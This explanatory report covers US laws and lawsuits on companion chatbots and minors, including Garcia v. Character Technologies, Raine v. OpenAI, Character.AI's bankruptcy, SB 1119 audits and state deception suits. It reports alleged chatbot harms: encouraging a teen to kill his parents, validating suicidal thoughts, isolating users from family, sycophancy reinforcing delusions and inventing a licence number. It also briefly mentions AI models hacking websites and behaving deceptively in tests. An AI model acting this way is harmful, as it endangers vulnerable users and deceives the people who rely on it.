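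The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that also criticised the GUARD Act, wants the Senate to reject the CHATBOT Act. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues for the group that the bill would prescribe the same monitoring system for very different ages and families. The EFF also objects that the bill would extend to 17-year-olds a consent rule Congress wrote for children under 13, even though 17-year-olds can borrow library books without a parent's permission. It warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil cases.

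EFF calls the conversation record required by the original CHATBOT Act permanent, which overstates the bill, since it sets no retention period. Many chatbots already keep old conversations so that users can reopen them. The new danger is mostly that someone else can read them. For a teenager asking about abuse at home or about being gay, that may be the person they most need to hide it from. SB 1119 makes an exception for alerts that would put a child at risk, but the original CHATBOT Act makes no such exception for the conversation record.

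Another objection is about age checks. The bill states that it does not require them, but it treats a company as knowing a user's age when the circumstances imply it. EFF's letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), argues that companies will therefore collect proof of age from adults too. Companies may well do this to avoid liability.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, also opposes the bill and says that parents can use existing tools. That argument is weak given the Snapchat figures. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* makes a better argument, that the bill would write a single product design into law, while a standard based on outcomes would allow others.

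Congress could keep most of the benefit without giving parents a full record of their children's conversations. It could require companies to set protective defaults, let parents adjust them and alert parents to serious danger, while keeping older teenagers' ordinary conversations private. Parents of a nine-year-old have a much stronger claim to read everything. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) says the bill would direct the National Science Foundation to study chatbots' effects on children, and the Government Accountability Office to report on how effective the family settings are.

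### Threats against other people

California's crisis protocols cover suicide and self-harm, not threats against others. However, SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt someone. Senator Kim's office promoted the CHAT Act 2.0 partly by citing a Texas case in which a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. A rule on reporting users to the police would not have addressed that case, because the alleged encouragement came from the chatbot.

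OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy came under scrutiny after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over violent conversations, and that staff had discussed telling the police. The company decided the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. It later loosened its criteria and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

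Therapists in California have had a duty to protect a patient's intended victim since the state's Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before breaking a confidence, whereas a chatbot company has only text from hundreds of millions of people, some of whom are writing fiction. Planned killings are also far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so even very accurate software would mostly flag people who pose no threat. A duty to report every flag would flood the police with innocent people's conversations. A duty to have trained staff quickly review the most serious flags and report the credible ones would be easier to defend.

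## Lawsuits by injured users and their families

Most of the new duties under state law start in 2027, too late for people who say a chatbot has already injured them. These people have mostly sued under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs developed by judges. Courts can use it to make a company pay for harm that no legislature foresaw, but the injured person has to prove the case.

### What a plaintiff must prove

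The two main claims are product liability and negligence. Product liability concerns the condition of the product, and in its strict form a company can lose even if it was careful. Negligence concerns the company's conduct. Each claim has four elements:

- **A product, or a duty.** Product liability applies only to products, which traditionally meant physical goods. In negligence, the plaintiff must instead show that the company owed users reasonable care.
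- **A defect, or a breach.** The plaintiff must show that the design was unsafe, that the company gave no adequate warning or that it was careless. A family might argue that a chatbot should have ended a conversation after the company's software had flagged hundreds of messages.
- **Causation.** The defect or carelessness must have contributed substantially to the injury, and the injury must have been a foreseeable result.
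- **Damage.** A death or a stay in hospital clearly counts. Many states make it harder to claim for distress or dependence without physical injury.

California law helps plaintiffs with the second element. Under one of its tests for defective design, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Causation is usually the hardest element to prove, and statistics rarely prove it. In the earlier example, a chatbot raises teenagers' yearly risk of a serious injury from 2.0% to 2.1%. Of every 210 users who suffer the injury, 200 would have suffered it anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's injury is 10 in 210, or about 5%. A civil plaintiff must show a chance above 50%, so the chatbot would have to more than double the risk. No family could win on these statistics alone, even if the chatbot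 injured thousands of teenagers a year.

Families rely on chat logs, which can show how a chatbot responded to one person over weeks or months. This evidence favours people who had dramatic conversations, because someone whom a chatbot slowly made lonelier would have little to show a jury.

### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, alleging that Character.AI's design had caused her son's death. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. They asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence was presented. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim.

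Conway signed her order on 20 May 2025. Moen (2026) goes through the order claim by claim in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a case list published by the app maker Veisund.

| Issue | Decision |
|---|---|
| Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices | These claims could go ahead |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no second attempt |
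| Alphabet | Dismissed, though Garcia could try again |
| Google | Had to face the remaining claims |
| The founders' objection that a Florida court had no power over them | They could raise it again after an exchange of evidence |
| Whether the chatbot's output is speech | Not decided |

Google had argued that it was only an investor and service provider, but Judge Conway refused to rule out its liability for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*).

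On product liability, the defendants argued that the app was not a product. Courts have long declined to treat the ideas in a book as a product, even when a reader is hurt by following them. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", such as what its characters said.

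The conversations themselves allegedly harmed Setzer, so the judge also had to connect them to the chatbot's design. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she wrote that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning favors plaintiffs, because almost anything a chatbot writes depends on some design choice.

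Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point, because the defendants had not explained why a language model's words should count as speech. She could have reconsidered the question with more evidence, but the case settled first.

The ruling does not bind other courts or determine what caused Setzer's death. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". Such wins also give plaintiffs bargaining power, because a company that loses at this stage has to hand over internal documents and prepare for a jury.

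### Settlement, dismissal and bankruptcy

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle in principle. Conway's court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings in this and several other family suits disclosed no settlement terms and contained no admission of liability.

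According to Moen, Garcia dropped her case on 15 October and three other family suits ended the same month, all "with prejudice", which means the families cannot bring the same claims again. The plaintiff in New York told her court that her agreement was part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. A California probate court had approved that settlement in July, and a referee approved the individual agreements on 11 October.

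The next day, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. The company also mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a blog post quoted in Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits probably contributed, but a company losing that much money could have failed without them.

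The company announced two winning bids on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would buy the app, brand and AI models for just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Neither sale is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

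### What bankruptcy means for later claimants

Anyone else whom Character.AI allegedly injured must now deal with bankruptcy law as well as tort law. Its bankruptcy filing automatically halted lawsuits against the company. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) explains that a claimant must file a "proof of claim" by a deadline called the bar date, unless the bankrupt company has already listed the claim correctly.

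That deadline could be especially hard on children. Many states pause the time limit for suing until a child turns 18, so someone injured at 13 can ordinarily wait several years, but a bar date may come within months. A bankruptcy court can appoint a representative for people who do not yet know they have a claim, as the Delaware court did for future abuse claimants in the Boy Scouts of America's bankruptcy.

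A claimant who files on time may still receive only part of what a jury would have awarded. Injury claims normally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what remains with other ordinary debts. Suppose the two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash and higher-ranking debts take $14.7 million:

- money left for ordinary creditors: $30 million
- ordinary business debts and injury claims: $50 million + $50 million = $100 million
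- payment per dollar owed: 30 cents

A family with a $5 million claim would receive $1.5 million. All the figures in this example are hypothetical except the sale proceeds, which still depend on the court's approval.

The buyer will probably not have to make up the difference. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the extent the law allows. Smirks and Pangs would be responsible for what the chatbots do under its ownership, but not normally for earlier injuries. But in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held that General Motors' bankruptcy sale could not block claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not properly notified the drivers. A family that never received notice of Character.AI's sale might make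 a similar argument, though the Delaware court need not follow that decision.

The automatic halt does not ordinarily protect other defendants, so a family could still sue Google or the founders. It would have to prove that those defendants contributed to the harm, which is harder than proving that Character.AI had a defect. Liability insurance is another possible source of money. Proskauer, a law firm, describes a Texas case in which a bankruptcy court refused to let an injured worker sue an oil-drilling company after its reorganisation just to reach its insurance. Courts worry about imposing costs on a business that is trying to recover, but this would matter less if Character Technologies sells everything and closes.

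Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects their privacy, but their chat logs may be the only good evidence in a future lawsuit. The court could require someone to keep the logs under seal until the deadline for filing claims has passed.

Bankruptcy weakens deterrence as well as compensation. A start-up with few assets has less to fear from a $50 million verdict than Google does, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring operators of companion chatbots to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the chatbots and charge more to cover dangerous ones.

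### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI, and more people have sued it. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his death. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and that it became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. They later alleged that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before he died. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

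OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. As NBC News and The Verge reported, it argued that:

- Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT
- he broke the terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users to get around safety measures
- his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm
- the terms limit the company's liability
- Section 230 bars the family's claims.

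Other plaintiffs followed, and seven of them asked the courts to put their cases and the Raines' before a single judge. In the accompanying memorandum, which appears with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT fosters psychological dependence through its memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and efforts to prolong conversations. Some plaintiffs lost a relative to suicide, and others survived what they describe as delusions that ChatGPT reinforced.

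Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and brought twelve cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and which documents OpenAI must hand over. Each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, another plaintiff, opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before most of the others and may have feared delay. Murphy's order did halt all twelve cases and bar further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over.

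First County Bank's case raises a different problem because the victim never used the chatbot. The bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her in August 2025, and it alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. OpenAI can argue that it owed Adams no duty and that her son's crime, rather than ChatGPT, caused her death.

Lawyers from Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, and their partners filed four more suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, the day eight state attorneys general also sued (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not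 argue, as it does in *Raine*, that an earlier illness was to blame for the death. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the four cases to join the coordinated proceeding, but its announcement gives no trial date.

According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, and later news coverage reports no such verdict. Social media companies were in a similar position until juries began hearing claims about the design of their products. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts the resulting verdicts at $375 million.

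### The free-speech defence

Companies argue that a chatbot's replies are speech and that awarding damages for speech suppresses it much as a ban would. The free-speech group FIRE makes this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, noting that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

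FIRE also criticises Conway's analysis as cursory, with some justification. People read a chatbot's replies for information, advice and stories. A government that could freely punish an operator for political opinions in its chatbot's replies would have a powerful tool of censorship. A higher court may well decide that the output is speech.

That would not necessarily defeat the lawsuits. Garcia argued that age checks and filters for obscene material are not speech, so a law requiring them would still let the company express whatever it liked, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. A chatbot also responds to one person's despair, whereas a song is the same for every listener. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and rejected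 her free-speech defence.

The strength of the reply depends on which defect the plaintiff alleges. The entries below are interpretations, and courts may disagree.

| Alleged defect | Can a court judge it without judging the words? | Link to the injury |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Indirect |
| Memory of personal details | Mostly | Indirect |
| No pause or alert after repeated internal warnings | Mostly | Fairly direct |
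| Sycophancy | Only partly, since it comes from training but appears in the words | Fairly direct |
| A reply that encourages suicide | No | Direct |

A claim over a missing age check raises few free-speech problems, but the missing check only explains how the child got access. An encouraging reply is much more clearly linked to the death, but the First Amendment is most likely to restrict claims based on such replies. Plaintiffs' best ground is probably the failure to pause the conversation or alert someone, because a jury can decide that OpenAI should have acted on its own warnings without ruling on any idea ChatGPT expressed.

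### The Section 230 defence

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing.

A chatbot company has a weak defense if it argues that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, because the model composes new replies and the company trained it to do so. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website was not immune from liability for questions it had written itself and required users to answer. A company whose software writes the whole reply has contributed much more. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text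 may not be protected by this immunity, although the Court did not decide the point.

Plaintiffs can also make an argument that doesn't depend on who wrote the reply. In 2021 another panel of the same appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The claim was about the design of Snap's product and did not treat the company as the publisher of anyone's message. A claim that a chatbot lacked alerts or age checks fits that reasoning well.

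The Section 230 defence is stronger when a user supplied the harmful content. In Pennsylvania's lawsuit, a Character.AI user wrote the description of the "Doctor of psychiatry" chatbot, so Section 230 might protect the company's decision to display it. The defence is weaker for the false licence number that the chatbot allegedly gave in conversation, because the model produced it.

### The causation and misuse defence

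Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. Many courts now accept exceptions, particularly when the defendant could foresee the suicide and had a duty to help prevent it. OpenAI's best argument in *Raine* is that Adam Raine was already ill, sought out the information and ignored repeated advice to get help.

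The best reply is that OpenAI knew of the risk. Its software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages, and it has published an estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. A company usually has to design for the misuse it can foresee, as carmakers do for bad drivers. Tort law also generally holds a defendant responsible for the harm it causes even if an existing illness made the victim more vulnerable. The family only has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, not the sole one.

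The terms of use are a weaker defence. Minors can usually cancel contracts, and parents who sue for wrongful death bring their own claim and never agreed to the terms. A rule against getting around safeguards also helps the company less if the safeguards fail during an ordinary long conversation, as OpenAI has acknowledged they can.

California juries can also divide the blame. If jurors put a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 60% of the fault to the user, the company would owe $4 million. Divided blame seems more likely in many of these cases than a complete victory for either side.

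Plaintiffs have a harder time proving that a company could have foreseen the harm when a user hurts someone else. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that argument depends on what the gunman told ChatGPT and what OpenAI's systems detected.

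Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### How chatbot statutes change the odds

A private right of action gives plaintiffs a second route to court. The statute can specify in advance what the company must do, so a jury does not have to decide whether a careful company would have had a crisis protocol. Statutory damages set a minimum award for plaintiffs who cannot quantify their loss. If the company must also pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, lawyers can afford to take smaller cases.

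California's SB 243 offers all of these advantages. A person harmed by a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and can get a court order to stop the violations. The law does not help the Raines, because it took effect after Adam's death.

The injury has to result from the violation, which is harder to show for some duties than for others. Suppose a teenager becomes severely depressed after months on a companion app that never showed the required break reminders. The family would have to show that the missing reminders contributed, which is difficult when nobody has shown that reminders work. The family could argue causation much more easily if the teenager had described a suicide plan to the chatbot and the operator had no crisis protocol.

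The $1,000 figure is also uncertain because SB 243 does not explain how to count violations. If the app omitted reminders on 100 nights, a court might award $100,000 for 100 violations or $1,000 for one continuing failure. Either sum is small compared with an ordinary award for a child's wrongful death. Statutory damages matter more when many users sue together. At $1,000 each, a million users would be owed $1 billion, enough to make almost any operator fix its reminders.

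Oregon's law, which starts in 2027, also provides $1,000 per violation. Washington's law instead relies on the state's consumer protection act, which allows courts to triple a plaintiff's damages, with a $25,000 cap on the increased award, and to order the company to pay legal fees. But the act covers only injuries to a person's "business or property", and Washington's Supreme Court held in 2009 that this excludes personal injuries. A parent might recover the cost of a subscription, but would probably still need an ordinary tort claim to recover damages for a child's death.

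The new duties may help with those ordinary claims too. In California, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the legislature intended the law to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Families can also compare a company's published crisis protocol with the chat logs. But companies can tell a jury that they did everything the legislature asked. Compliance is usually not a complete defence, but it is evidence of reasonable care, so a vague or weak statute can make a lawsuit harder to win.

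### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a national product liability claim for AI. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main disputes in *Garcia* nationwide. Injured people and public authorities could sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

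The bill focuses on developers, whereas most state chatbot laws apply to operators. A family could therefore sue the company that trained a dangerous model even if a small, poorly funded firm had sold it as a companion. Firms that deploy someone else's model could also be liable, for example if they substantially modified it. States could keep their own stronger protections.

The drawback is that developers would face claims over uses they did not choose and may not be able to see. They might respond by refusing to license models to companion apps, or by restricting what every customer can do with them. Some of that caution would be welcome, but it would also affect products that have never hurt anyone.

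The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. If it became law, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and companies could still raise a First Amendment defense, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment by calling a chatbot a product.

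## Audits, reporting and enforcement by public authorities

Public authorities can act before anyone is hurt. They can make a company examine its product before release, demand internal documents, or sue over a practice that affects millions of users. Families can sue only after an injury, and each family has to prove what a chatbot did to one person.

### Risk assessments under SB 1119

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The enacted text on GovBuddy lists four kinds of harm to consider:

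- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must summarise its test results, describe its methods and cite the research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

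Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. An operator that excludes children avoids almost all of the law's duties and only has to establish users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

The law doesn't require operators to publish the assessment or send it to the state. Parents get a "child safety policy", which describes the safeguards in general terms. For the first 18 months, a company could write a poor assessment without anyone outside the company routinely reading it.

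### Who audits, and who sees the result

Independent audits begin later. Operators with a chatbot already on the market must have their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which almost certainly exempts companies the size of Character.AI. Companion products did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in the test with simulated teenagers, so the exemption may cover many of the products that most need an audit.

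A second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029 they must register with a state agency, and they may not audit their own work or any company where they have a conflict of interest, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The operator still chooses and pays the auditor. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bars this only during the audit.

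SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the one that should apply relies on AB 1405 for detailed independence rules. Those rules bind registered auditors, but nobody has to register until the day the first audits are due. Auditors who finish in 2028 may therefore not have to follow them, although SB 1119 still requires an "independent third-party auditor". The version that should apply also drops a requirement for the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

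California legislators had considered a stronger system in a parallel bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in April, when it differed from the enacted law in several ways.

| | AB 2023, April 2026 | SB 1119, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before some risky modifications |
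| Standard for the audit | Regulations from the attorney general | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | A summary, and the full report only "for cause" |
| What researchers can see | Reports, under confidentiality agreements, and anonymised data | Only what the public sees |
| What the public can see | An annual report from the attorney general | A high-level summary from the operator |

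Under SB 1119, the attorney general receives only a summary of the audit findings that the operator writes, although the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, says that the findings go to the attorney general. A company officer must confirm that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

Business groups objected to an earlier version partly because too few firms can audit AI, according to CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026). They also argued that auditors would struggle to decide what counts as severe emotional harm to a hypothetical child. Both complaints have merit. The 2029 deadline gives the auditing market time to grow, and Ramos reported that another new law, SB 813, will establish a framework for independent AI audits. But neither the deadline nor SB 813 defines severe emotional harm.

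Facebook's experience shows that audits of this kind can be unreliable. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years. In 2017, PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The period it reviewed included months when Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data.

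### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot follows SB 1119's fixed settings, such as ending a child's session after an hour. A rule against encouraging self-harm is much harder to check because a chatbot may answer the same message safely 999 times and dangerously once.

If an auditor runs 3,000 test conversations that resemble real use and finds no encouragement of self-harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. On a service where children have a million conversations a day, there could be almost 1,000 dangerous ones daily at that rate. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about three million test conversations with no encouragement of self-harm.

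A random sample of children's real conversations would be more informative, because it would include long conversations and nobody would have to guess what children write. If reviewers found 12 serious failures in 10,000 conversations, the true rate would probably lie between 0.06% and 0.21%. Reviewers would need to remove names and other identifying details first, but some children would still be recognisable from what they had confided.

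SB 1119 doesn't clearly give auditors either kind of evidence. They can see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, which may not include chat logs or access to the model. Operators may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the tests the operator ran on its safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat them. So an audit could confirm that a company followed its procedures without establishing how its chatbot treats children.

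AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they could not examine. This list could be the most useful part of the report, but neither the summary for the attorney general nor the public summary has to include it.

Chatbots also change between audits. SB 1119 requires an extra audit before a substantial modification only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, so a company that looks less carefully for problems will need fewer audits. The GPT-4o update, for example, might not have triggered one, because OpenAI had not tested it for sycophancy and could easily have reported no increase in risk.

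### Recall, named executives and notices to users

In November 2025, Georgetown Law (2025) published 17 measures against sycophancy proposed by Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, all former federal consumer-protection officials. They doubted that companies would adopt the measures voluntarily, because many of the measures conflict with how the companies make money. The entries below compare some of the proposals with SB 1119.

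| Proposal | In SB 1119? |
|---|---|
| Recall a chatbot if the company cannot control dangerous sycophancy | No |
| Make named executives responsible for sycophancy | Partly: auditors assess whether senior staff have responsibility for compliance, but the company need not name them publicly |
| Independent audits, ideally by government agencies | Partly: private auditors |
| A public log of incidents and corrections | Partly: operators must accept reports from July 2027 and the attorney general from 2028, but neither has to publish them |
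| Direct notice to users exposed to harmful sycophancy | No, though parents must receive notice in some emergencies |
| An end to making money from minors' data, including through AI training | Largely: operators may not sell the data or use it beyond limited purposes, but may show some advertising |
| Publication of safety tests before release | No |

A recall is technically easy for a chatbot, since the company controls the software and users have nothing to return. OpenAI has already done something similar with the GPT-4o update. But no authority clearly has the legal power to order a chatbot recall. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of toys and appliances, but its power over software alone is doubtful.

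Withdrawal can also distress the people most attached to a product. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. A recall order could allow a short transition for ordinary features while stopping the most dangerous ones immediately.

The proposal for direct notices follows the FTC's 2021 settlement with Flo, a period-tracking app that had to tell users it had shared their health information with other companies. Unlike data sharing, sycophancy is a matter of degree, so a chatbot company that reported every flattering reply would write to almost everyone, and users would ignore the notices. Notices make more sense for serious cases, such as months of replies that supported a delusion. Even then, a clinician should help with the wording, because an abrupt message could frighten someone who still holds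 the belief.

A public incident log would be simpler and could reveal a new problem across several companies. But it would count reports rather than injuries, so a company that made reporting easy would look worse than one that hid its reporting form.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies profit from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and use what people disclose in conversation. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for such a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

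The orders rely on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel answers for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. These studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

In June 2026, Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the chatbot report was still to come and would give legislators empirical evidence. The report could supply some data that surveys cannot, such as how companies measure harm to children. But many states had already written their laws without it. Ferguson also said the study would inform the agency's enforcement, which he signalled would start cautiously.

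A separate FTC investigation could lead to a lawsuit sooner. On 14 October 2026, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited an unnamed source who said they seek documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Incidents in which AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests prompted much of the scrutiny, so the investigation may produce little about companionship or children.

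### Letters from attorneys general

In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal rules on chatbots and children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies. They warned the companies that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children.

In December, 42 attorneys general sent a more specific letter about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, and for direct notices to users exposed to harmful replies. Both requests resemble the Georgetown proposals from the previous month.

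The letter also called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A dark pattern is a design that undermines a user's ability to choose freely, such as a hidden cancellation button. Consumer-protection agencies already pursue companies over dark patterns, so the label would let them act against flattery without a new statute. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the label, because flattery influences what the user wants rather than obstructing a choice the user has already made, as a hidden button does.

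Neither letter was legally binding, but both put the companies on notice. A company that received the December letter will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the danger. That could matter under a statute like SB 1119, which sets a higher maximum penalty for intentional violations than for negligent ones.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, alleging that it had put profit ahead of safety. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* describes the case as the first by a state against an AI chatbot company. The bankruptcy of Character Technologies should not stop that suit or Pennsylvania's, because the automatic halt on lawsuits generally exempts governments enforcing public-protection laws. Collecting a fine would be harder, since the states would have to claim the money alongside other creditors.

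### Why the states accuse OpenAI of deception

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. The October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but each was filed in its own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel.

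The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when it knew of serious dangers. A deception claim usually requires a state to show three things:

1. The company made a statement, or left something out.
2. This was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.
3. It concerned something that would matter to the consumer's decision.

A state usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death or illness, which is the hardest thing to prove in a private suit. OpenAI's other main defences are also weaker here, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims and Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising.

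The states still have to identify statements that were false and important. Their complaints cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on OpenAI's app, its history as a non-profit, and an allegedly unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The age ratings look like the best evidence, because they give parents specific information when deciding whether to allow the app. The research pledge seems weaker, because few parents choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget, and a broken promise is a lie only if the company never meant to keep it.

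OpenAI can point out that it has disclosed many of these dangers, including that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. These disclosures may help it defend statements it made afterwards, but they also show what the company knew. A court might reasonably doubt that a technical blog post corrects the impression a parent gets from an app store.

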